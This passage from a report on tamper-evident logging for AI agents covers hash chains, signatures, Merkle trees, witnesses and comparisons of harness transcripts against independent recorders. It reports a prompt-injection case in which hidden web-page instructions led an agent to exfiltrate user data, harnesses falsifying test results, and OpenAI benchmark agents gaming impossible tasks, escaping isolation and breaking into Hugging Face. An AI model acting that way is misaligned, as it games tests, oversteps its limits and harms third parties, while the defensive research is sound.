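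Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering more systematically by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because each event in their format carries only the previous event's hash, so no later event holds the hash of the last one. When they grouped events into batches and stored a separate fingerprint of each batch, they caught all ten.

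Those rates apply to a forger who edits an event and leaves the rest of the log unchanged. A forger who also recomputed the later hashes and the batch fingerprints would leave a consistent log, as in the bottom row of the table. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that after a break-in, detecting that the end of a log is missing requires a copy held on another machine.

### Signatures and the four integrity levels

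A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the data. If the harness signs every hash, an intruder who can edit the log file but can't reach the private key can no longer recompute the chain undetected, because the new hashes would have no valid signatures.

Signatures give less protection against the manufacturer itself, which owns the private key and can sign a new chain. But if the manufacturer gave the supplier a signed h₄ in March and produces a log ending in a signed h₄′ in April, the supplier can prove that the manufacturer signed two different histories. This works only if the supplier kept the March signature.

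Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of an agent's record on a scale of four levels.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | People can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | A third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

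The scale is a quick way to compare products, but it ranks formats and doesn't account for who holds the keys and the latest hash. A manufacturer that signs its log with its own key reaches level 3 and can still rewrite the whole log. If it instead kept an unsigned chain and sent the supplier the latest hash every hour, it would only reach level 2, but the supplier would be much better protected. The levels also aren't strictly cumulative, because append-only storage at level 1 prevents someone from cutting off the end of the log, while a chain in an ordinary file at level 2 doesn't.

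### Destroying keys after use

An intruder who takes over the logging machine will probably find the signing key on it. One remedy is to change the key after every entry and destroy the old one. The intruder then cannot forge entries from before the break-in without being detected. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property "forward integrity" in 1997.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out a full scheme, which they also published as a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Leaving out its encryption, it works like this:

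1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A₀.
2. For entry j, the logging machine extends the hash chain. It then uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a message authentication code, which is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one together with a fixed label, and irretrievably deletes Aⱼ.

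The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀, so it can check every entry. An intruder who breaks in at 10:50 finds only the key for the next entry and can't reverse the hash to get the key for 10:41. The intruder can delete the 10:41 entry but can't write a replacement that passes the check.

The scheme also helps detect when the end of a log is missing. When the machine closes a log properly, it writes a closing entry and destroys the last key. An intruder can't create a valid closing entry earlier in the log, so the trusted machine has reason to suspect a log that stops without one. The intruder also can't delete the whole log and claim it never existed, because the trusted machine has a record that it was started.

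Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography can't protect entries made after an attacker takes over the logging machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They add that tampering can't be detected until the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. If the two machines always have a fast, reliable connection, they say the logging machine should just send each entry to the trusted machine as it is made.

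Forward integrity also assumes that the log's keeper is honest until the break-in. This is reasonable for a case where a fraudster hacks the manufacturer on 3 March, but a dishonest manufacturer could keep a secret copy of A₀ and regenerate every key later. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat the logger as untrusted throughout.

The trusted machine that checks the log knows A₀, so it could also forge entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, so an auditor can check entries without being able to write them.

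### A current version inside the operating system

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an operating system's records of what programs do, such as opening files and connecting to networks. The paper's system, Nitro, runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

An attacker's first steps leave records, but the attacker may have full control of the machine moments later, so a logger needs to protect each record quickly. Some loggers queue new records and process them afterwards, which gives the attacker time to alter the queue. Nitro computes a record's authentication code as soon as it creates the record, then immediately replaces the key.

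Zhao and colleagues also found a weakness in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored its codes unencrypted beside the records. An attacker could delete the most recent records and restore an old code that matched the shortened log. Nitro combines the codes into a running total and occasionally saves an encrypted copy, which an attacker can't turn back into the total for the shortened log.

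If the final total is wrong, an auditor can also look for the latest saved copy that still matches and trust the records up to that point. The manufacturer could then still rely on the evidence from 3 March even if someone altered an entry on 20 March. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two attack scenarios, one of which cut the log off at random points. They repeated each experiment 20 times, and Nitro detected the alteration and correctly extracted the unmodified records every time. They had set Nitro to save a code for every record, which is more often than in normal use.

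The researchers' stress tests showed that loggers also lose records without any tampering, because they drop them under heavy load. Across seven demanding workloads, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost 31–98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. When the researchers added their cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper detection, its losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. An operator that adds tamper detection to an existing high-volume logger could therefore record far fewer events, although the remaining records would be better protected.

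### Proving one record among a million

Suppose the manufacturer's log for March has a million records, and the supplier wants proof that r₂ is one of them. With a hash chain, the manufacturer would have to provide a hash for every record between r₂ and the end of the log. For a randomly chosen record, that averages half a million hashes, or 16 MB. If the proof required the records themselves rather than their hashes, the supplier would also see other companies' business.

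A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For the four records of the payment:

- a₁ = H(r₁), a₂ = H(r₂), a₃ = H(r₃), a₄ = H(r₄)
- b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)
- root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

To prove that r₂ belongs to the log, the manufacturer gives the supplier r₂, a₁ and b₂. The supplier hashes r₂ to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b₁, and combines that with b₂ to get the root. If this root matches the one the supplier already has from a trusted source, r₂ was in the log in exactly that form. The supplier never sees the other three records.

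Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n records contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million records, that is about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, plus the record itself.

Crosby and Wallach's prototype shows the same effect at a larger scale. It needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events. A classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

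Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an auditor demand proof that a newer root extends an older one without changing any earlier event. This second kind of proof matters more in a dispute with the log's keeper. A manufacturer could keep two logs, one with the true account number for the auditor and one with a false number for the supplier. Each log would have a valid root and pass every check when examined alone. But if the auditor and the supplier compare the roots they have received, the manufacturer cannot prove that one extends the other.

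Tamper detection depends on auditors checking the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will ever audit a particular root is free to tamper with the events under it. But auditors don't all have to check every root, as long as someone might check each one. Random checks would soon catch a logger who tampered regularly.

The tree can also help an auditor check that search results are complete. Suppose each junction in the tree also stores the largest payment anywhere below it. An auditor who asks for every payment over $40,000 can then verify that the manufacturer left out none that are in the log, because any branch the manufacturer skips must have a maximum of $40,000 or less. The check cannot detect a payment that nobody recorded.

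A root on its own is no harder to replace than the last hash of a chain. The tree makes checking little enough work that outsiders can do it often, but they still need a root that the keeper can't change.

### Putting the latest hash out of the keeper's reach

**Trusted timestamps.** A timestamp authority is an outside organisation that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. If the manufacturer had h₄ timestamped at 11:00 on 3 March, it could prove that the record of the email existed by then and was not invented three weeks later. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing each period's root in a medium such as a newspaper. A document added between two published roots must then date from that interval, and anyone can verify this without the logger's help.

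A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record may still be false. If the timestamping authority doesn't keep track of whose hashes it stamps, a manufacturer could also maintain two versions of its log, have both stamped, and later produce the more convenient one.

**Write-once storage.** The cryptographic methods all detect damage only after it has happened. Schneier and Kelsey write that to prevent deletion, an operator needs to record the log on something that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cloud providers now offer storage that blocks deletion for a set period, and some financial record-keeping rules provide for write-once storage.

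Write-once storage preserves the records themselves, while a witness holds only a hash. If the manufacturer has overwritten r₂, the witness's copy of h₄ can be used to detect the change but not to recover the original account number. A write-once copy would still contain the number. This protection depends on who controls the equipment. Some products enforce the write-once rule only through software on ordinary disks, which an insider with full access may be able to bypass. An operator can also always claim to have lost the disk.

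Suppose the manufacturer's accountants act as the outside witness and receive "4 records, h₄" at 11:00. If the manufacturer later edits any of those records, the recomputed hash won't match. If it removes r₄, the length won't match either. The accountants learn nothing about the records' contents, so they hold no sensitive data, unlike the third parties Tan had in mind.

The witness can't help detect changes made before it receives its first copy of the hash. If someone altered r₂ at 10:55, the hash sent to the witness at 11:00 would already cover the altered version. Sending copies more often shortens this window and also narrows down when a later change occurred.

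Two organisations can witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe logging machines that regularly record one another's current hashes in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. The manufacturer and the supplier could do the same, though each would have to continue for years in case of a dispute.

### Is a public blockchain worth it?

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Their recorder gathers events into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and hashes the tree's root, Mₜ, together with the previous batch's result: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). Only the 32-byte Rₜ and a reference to the previous value go on the blockchain, with no event data.

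They tested this by creating ten forks, in which a log's keeper maintains two versions of it. Without the blockchain, they detected none of the forks because each version was internally consistent. With it, they detected all ten because the second version's batches didn't match the published values.

The estimated cost for 100,000 events is $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These estimates use computing fees measured on a test network and an assumed price for the currency, so the dollar figures will vary. If the agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves the latest 100 seconds unprotected.

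Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system's advantage over a timestamp authority or a shared public log is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They concede that a chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that parties with an agreed auditor may find a timestamp authority or shared log cheaper and simpler. They didn't test their system against those alternatives.

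The manufacturer and its supplier already have a contract, which could name a witness. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers, because they have no such contract. Someone still has to preserve the records, because without them the published hash would only prove that a log once existed. Someone also has to watch for late entries, because an operator might delay publishing a batch until it had decided what the batch should contain.

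### What does tamper detection cost?

Tamper detection takes little computing for agents. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds for their tool, Aegis, but that figure covers the whole path of a tool call through the software, including extracting the text, sending it to a separate service and back, classifying it, and checking it against policy. It is therefore mostly a poor guide to the time spent on logging. Measurements from the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues come closer to covering the log alone.

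| System | What it processed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach (2009) | 80 million computer system events | 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with signing done elsewhere |
| Nitro, by Zhao and colleagues | Operating system records under heavy load | At most 2.2% of log data lost |
| Aegis, by Nian and colleagues | 1,000 tool calls, including policy checks | Median 8.3 ms; 99% took no more than 23.1 ms |
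| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 10,000 simulated agent events | Median 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Requests with one tool call, including identity checks | Average 174 microseconds |

These figures come from different machines and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the systems, but they show that hashing and signing take very little time next to a model call. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, and their full system added a median of 14 microseconds per event. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per simulated event, mostly because their records have more fields. Preparing a blockchain entry, which happens once per batch, took about 30 milliseconds and could run in the background.

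Zhao and colleagues found heavy losses in workloads that produce operating system records very rapidly. An agent that makes a tool call every few seconds produces records far more slowly, so a log of its tool calls should not have the same problem. The problem could return if an operator also records everything the agent's computer does.

### Which attacks does each mechanism detect?

The mechanisms in this section cannot detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, and researchers have demonstrated that a chain can be valid even when its records are false. These mechanisms also cannot detect an event that never reached the log, because the harness would give the next event the next number, which leaves no gap in the sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals for this reason.

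In the table, the forger can rewrite the stored log and recompute any hash, but doesn't have the keys or outside copies mentioned in each row. "Deletion" means removing entries from the middle of the log, and "truncation" means removing them from the end.

| Mechanism | Alteration | Deletion | Reordering | Truncation | False entry at the time of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Only if the forger leaves later hashes unchanged | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | No | No |
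| Chain with signed hashes | Yes, unless the forger has the private key | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | No | No, but it identifies the key that signed |
| Chain with keys destroyed after use | Yes, for entries before the break-in | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | Yes, if a closing entry or protected running total is required | No |
| Merkle tree | Yes, if the auditor has a trusted root | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | Yes, if the trusted root covers the missing end | No |
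| Trusted timestamp on the latest hash | Yes, for entries it covers | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | Only if the auditor has a timestamp that covers the missing end | No |
| Write-once storage | Prevents it, if the storage itself is secure | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | No |
| Outside witness | Yes, up to its latest copy | Same as alteration | Same as alteration | Yes, up to its latest copy | No |

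## Who should write the record?

If the manufacturer's harness had fabricated the supplier's email at 10:40, a minute before it changed the bank details, every later check for tampering would still pass. The supplier could accept that the cryptography is sound and still object that the manufacturer's own software is the only source for the email.

Dai and colleagues tested this case with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its transcript and modified the harness to write falsehoods as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never made, that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

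### Gaps that nobody intended

A transcript can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for fixing software bugs, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, or includes an argument that the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran the released version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the transcripts of 19 of the 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across all runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

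The refused calls never ran, so these transcripts were right about what the agent did, but they left out some of what it had tried to do, which can matter just as much in a dispute. Suppose the manufacturer's model had made two calls in a single reply, one to change the bank details and one to message a manager for confirmation. If the harness refused that reply and the model then sent only the change, the transcript would show no sign that the agent had tried to contact the manager.

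Such gaps were uncommon in the study as a whole. Among 365 unaltered transcripts, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader with only the transcripts couldn't have identified the misleading ones, because each looked complete.

The audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, suggests that few operators could find such gaps today. Thirteen kept no audit record of the kind the researchers were looking for, and the other three kept an append-only log that the same software wrote. A language model judged each framework by reading its source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit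 leaves out products whose source code isn't public, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How well can a reader judge a transcript?

A careful reader might still spot a false transcript by its inconsistencies. To measure this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents with invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Three AI models read the resulting transcripts, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code change, both of which the researchers had produced themselves. Human volunteers repeated several of the measurements.

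Each reader had to name the fault the agent had addressed and quote the passages that supported that answer. A fixed rule then classified every quoted passage by who had written it. The researchers counted a passage as corroborated unless the agent had written it. This standard is generous because it includes tool results that the harness recorded.

For the question about tampering, the readers saw 115 original transcripts and an altered copy of each, in which the researchers had removed, changed or invented one entry. No reader saw both versions of a transcript in the same session.

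| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered transcripts flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

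The models were good at naming the fault. Three people who regraded a sample were stricter than the AI graders, though, so the percentages may be somewhat high. With just the failing test and the final code change, Claude still named the fault in 64% of runs. With an outside capture of the run's processes, files and screen output in place of the transcript, it reached 86%. For diagnosis, a record from outside the harness was nearly as useful as the harness's own.

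All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before running the agents with GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on those transcripts, and the actual figure was 30. Only 16–22% of the passages the models quoted came from someone other than the agent or the harness. That share is low partly by design, because the only such material was the two items from the researchers. The overrating is more worrying, because a model summarising a transcript for an investigator may present the agent's account of itself as independent confirmation.

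Gemini flagged the most altered transcripts, but it also mistakenly flagged two in five of the originals. If an investigator had 100 transcripts, 10 of them altered, Gemini would flag about 46 at the rates in the table, and fewer than 9 of those would be altered. Claude would flag about 10, half of them correctly, and would miss the other 5 altered transcripts.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the 14 aider transcripts with the invented claim about passing tests, it quoted the claim as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the transcript was a faithful account, it objected to all 14. Asking directly didn't help with missing replies. Claude called 7 of the 14 transcripts with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. An investigator should ask the direct question, but shouldn't take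 a reassuring answer as evidence that nothing is missing.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

However a harness behaves, it has to call the model and act on something, such as files or other programs. Dai and colleagues put an independent recorder at both points. It logged every request the harness sent to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. They ran the recorder as a separate process. In the strictest tests, the harness could reach the model only through the recorder and had no permission to write the recorder's entries.

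They then split both accounts into small units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the inputs of one tool call, or one tool result. If R is the set of units the recorder holds and T is the set in the transcript, a program can compare them in both directions:

- R ∖ T, the units that the recorder has and the transcript lacks, are omissions.
- T ∖ R, the units that the transcript has and the recorder lacks, are fabrications or changed entries.

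For the disputed payment, the comparison might look like this.

| Unit | Recorder | Transcript | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the supplier's email | Present | Present | The accounts agree |
| Model asks a manager to confirm the change | Present | Absent | Omitted from the transcript |
| "The supplier confirmed this by phone" | Absent | Present | Fabricated in the transcript |
| New account number in the tool call | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 9026 | Changed in the transcript |

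The changed account number shows up whichever record is checked against the other, because the version ending in 4471 appears only in the recorder's log and the version ending in 9026 only in the transcript. The agreement in the top row shows that the harness sent the model this text, but not that the supplier wrote it.

The comparison has the advantage of not relying on a reader's judgement, since the models identified the fault no more often when the researchers simply gave them the recorder's log as well. It needs a short rule for each harness's transcript format, 15 to 26 lines of code, to split the file into units. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes, such as error messages. The rest of the comparison code took about 230 lines.

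The researchers tested the comparison several times.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 aider runs with false transcripts | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one transcript at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
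| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the held-out test, the comparison flagged almost a third of the honest transcripts when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced this to one false alarm by adding exemptions after reading some of those transcripts, so the lower figure isn't a fair measure of how the method would do on new transcripts.

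The 84 runs of November 2026 avoided the problem because the researchers fixed the rules and the exemptions before the first run. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions, and reported no fabrication or change in any of the 84 unaltered transcripts. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were real omissions of tool calls by SWE-agent. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared 199 honest transcripts with the recorder's log of a different task, and the comparison flagged every one.

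The scoring script that the researchers had prepared couldn't properly read the database of one of the last two harnesses, and by its count the comparison found only 47 of the 56 alterations across both. The figure of 52 is based on a way of reading the database that they settled on afterwards.

They also tried two harder cases. In one, they gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the recorder's entries, and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The original rules caught 65 of its 100 attempts over two rounds. After the first round, the researchers changed one line, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second, though they also raised some false alarms on one harness. A method like this will probably need continued maintenance to keep working against people who study it.

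In the other case, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before sending it to the model and writing it to the transcript, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The recorder's other half had logged each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where the harness made it, with no false alarms in 14 runs where it did not. A record of model traffic shows what the harness sent to the model, but an investigator needs a record of the actions themselves to check whether it was true.

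### What these results depend on

The evidence comes from coding agents on fourteen tasks, and no run lasted longer than seven minutes. Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses under one operator, and a script or an AI model made most of the alterations. An agent that handles invoices for weeks, with several helpers and outside services, would produce a messier record. The principle should still apply there, but the detection rates may differ.

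The absence of false alarms in 140 transcripts is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. That rate would be tolerable for a company that compares records only after a complaint, but a burden for one that checks all of its 1,000 daily agent runs, since it could face 20 false alarms a day.

The recorder added a median of only about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. The researchers' version used 2.78 times as much storage as the transcripts, mainly because it kept repeated copies of files that some harnesses rewrite at every step. The necessary content alone used 1.08 times as much.

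The most important assumption is that the operator is honest. The harness could not write to the recorder's log, but the operator owned the database and could have changed anything in it. If the manufacturer runs both the harness and the recorder, the supplier gets both accounts of events from the same company.

The model provider's copy can help with this. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Each was identical to the recorder's version, and the comparison gave the same findings with either copy. With the last two harnesses, though, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The researchers collected the 708 copies within 24 hours, so this doesn't show that a copy would still exist when a supplier complains after three weeks.

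### The idea before AI agents

Long before anyone built AI agents, researchers studied how to check a computer whose owner might lie. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. If it leaves a message out, the other party to that message can have proof that it existed. Any participant can also replay another's log through a correct copy of the software to see whether that computer behaved as it should have.

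*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended this to whole computers running unmodified software. The system attaches a signed fingerprint of the log to every outgoing message. The recipient keeps the fingerprints, so the machine's owner can't later produce a different log without the recipient noticing. In a test on the online game Counter-Strike, the method could detect all 26 cheats that the researchers had downloaded. The auditor didn't have to trust the player, the player's computer or the recording software on it.

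Both systems rely on the software always giving the same output for the same input, which a language model often doesn't. But a model usually runs on the provider's computers, so its replies reach the harness over the network like any other message. An auditor could in principle feed the recorded replies to a correct copy of the harness and check that it makes the same tool calls, without predicting what the model would say.

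*PeerReview* also describes a limit that applies to every recorder here. A log can accurately record a message that is false. If a weather station reports a gale on a calm day, its message log can be accurate, and only another station or a satellite image would expose the false report. Similarly, in the payment case, every recorder on the manufacturer's side could accurately log the arrival of a forged email without revealing the forgery.

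### Where should the recorder sit?

A recorder can only log what passes its position. The table compares six positions.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool calls, retries, approvals and the harness's own decisions | Anything the harness doesn't report, and much of what the programs it starts go on to do | The operator |
| Proxy for model traffic | The exact input and output of each model call | Actions and their true results | The operator |
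| Tool gateway | Tool calls sent through it, with policy decisions and approvals | The model's full input, and actions that don't use the gateway | The operator |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, and in some designs model traffic | The reason for an action, and events on other companies' machines | Whoever administers the machine, usually the operator |
| External system | The request that arrived and what the system did with it | Everything that led up to the request, and attempts that never arrived | The organisation that runs the system |
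| Model provider | The model calls it received and answered | Actions and their true results | The AI company |

The operator usually controls the first four positions, so moving the recorder out of the harness protects the record against a faulty or compromised harness, but not against a dishonest operator. An external system helps against a dishonest operator only if someone else runs it. For example, the manufacturer can edit its supplier database, even though the database is outside the harness, but it can't edit the bank's records.

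**Harness and proxy.** *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design for collecting signed evidence from agents. A recorder can attach to the harness's event notifications, to its transcript, or to a proxy that carries model and tool calls. The design keeps the stored logs and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, so the agent can't rewrite the logs. The paper warns that a session may never reach the recorder, and that a missing session doesn't mean the agent passed any check.

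A proxy, which relays messages between the harness and the model, would have captured the full model input that Gruber and Hilgert couldn't recover from OpenClaw's files. That missing input is one of the largest gaps in the records of an ordinary installation.

A **tool gateway** is a service that every tool call is supposed to pass through before reaching the tool, so it is a good place to record whether the call was permitted. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework called AgentBound, in which the agent signs the requested action, and the gateway then signs the action, the agent's signature and the policy decision together. A later change to any of them would invalidate the gateway's signature.

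*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires a signed receipt whenever the system allows, refuses or defers an action. Each receipt must contain the action and its parameters, the person on whose behalf the agent acted, the matching policy and the outcome. If someone approved the action, the receipt must also include the approver's identity, the decision and the time. These fields cover most of what the manufacturer would need to prove prior approval, but none records what the approver saw on the screen.

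**Operating system.** If an agent runs a script that starts several other programs, a recorder in the harness may log only that the script succeeded. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records from outside the agent's software, using eBPF, a Linux feature that can safely run small monitoring programs in the core of the operating system.

AgentSight reads messages between the agent and the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and it logs the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. It then links each action to a reply from the model by checking whether the agent's program started the program that acted, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the action. A second AI model checks the combined record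 for suspicious behaviour.

In one trial, a coding agent followed a link to a web page whose hidden instructions led it to send a file of user account information to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events and condensed it to 37, and the second model identified an attack. Across three coding jobs with Claude Code, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each job only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, and they report case studies rather than detection or false alarm rates. AgentSight also infers the links between replies and actions, so an investigator should be able to look at the two original streams.

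Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe another recorder at this level in *Agent-Warden*, which follows an agent's influence through files. In their test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. A tracing tool inside the agent's application recorded none of the later steps, because nobody had connected the other program to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the sequence in all 120 runs, with a slowdown of 0.2–3.5%. It doesn't record prompts, so it can show that the agent's file reached the other program but not why the agent wrote it. It is also designed to err towards linking too much. Cui and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the operating system's core, and that the privileged software that installs the recorder is trustworthy. A dishonest operator could break the second assumption on its own machine.

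The external system that receives an agent's request is in a good position to confirm it, because it has direct evidence of the request and doesn't depend on the agent's operator. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. When a service such as a bank receives a call from an agent, it signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public tamper-evident log. The owner can later find the receipts, decrypt them and compare them with the operator's account.

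The protocol mainly protects a customer whose agent runs on someone else's computers. Here the manufacturer both owns and operates its agent, so the supplier could read the bank's receipt only if the manufacturer decrypted it. The manufacturer couldn't forge a receipt, however. A receipt contains only hashes of the request and the response, so someone would also have to keep the originals.

Figuera acknowledges that a call that never reaches a participating service leaves no receipt, and that the protocol can't detect a false account if every service colludes with the operator. The most immediate obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts today. This may not matter much for payments, because banks keep their own records, but it matters more for a small web service that might delete its logs within days.

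**Choosing a combination.** The manufacturer could document most of the disputed payment with a proxy for model traffic, a tool gateway and the bank's records. The proxy's log would contain the email as the model received it, the gateway's log would contain the change of bank details and any approval, and the bank could confirm where the $48,000 went. The supplier might still suspect the manufacturer of falsifying the proxy's log. If the model provider kept its copy of the 3 March call and the email is in it, no employee invented the email three weeks later. To rule out the harness having invented it that morning, the supplier would need a copy from a mail server the manufacturer doesn't control.

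## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about agent evidence?

Dai and colleagues tested their comparison on coding runs of under seven minutes, all under one operator. In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had done over several days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No single organisation held all the evidence.

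OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code, mostly hoping to find something that would help them pass the test.

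OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

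### Who held which records?

| Holder | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own platform, and some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox | The agents' transcripts, and at first the identity of their operator |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with the models' reasoning, monitoring alerts, and records from Artifactory and other infrastructure | Parts of many runs, and until 20 July any known link to Hugging Face |
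| METR and Redwood Research | Copies from OpenAI of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| A threat-intelligence company | 510 files that agents had left in two public repositories | Everything outside a period of under nine hours |

The outside sandbox was a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base. While Hugging Face was shutting the agents out, it retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox. It based its reconstruction mainly on those logs, although it neither owned the machine they came from nor had prepared it for an investigation.

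The threat-intelligence company collected its evidence by accident. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that the company's monitoring system had automatically catalogued 544 objects that the agents stored in public, and had retrieved 510 of them. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled those copies or their timestamps, but the copies cover only 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

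### What could Hugging Face reconstruct on its own?

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary of its findings. The company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It first mapped the sandbox logs to particular commands, then matched those commands with entries in its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of the material they sent, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it with an AI model's help.

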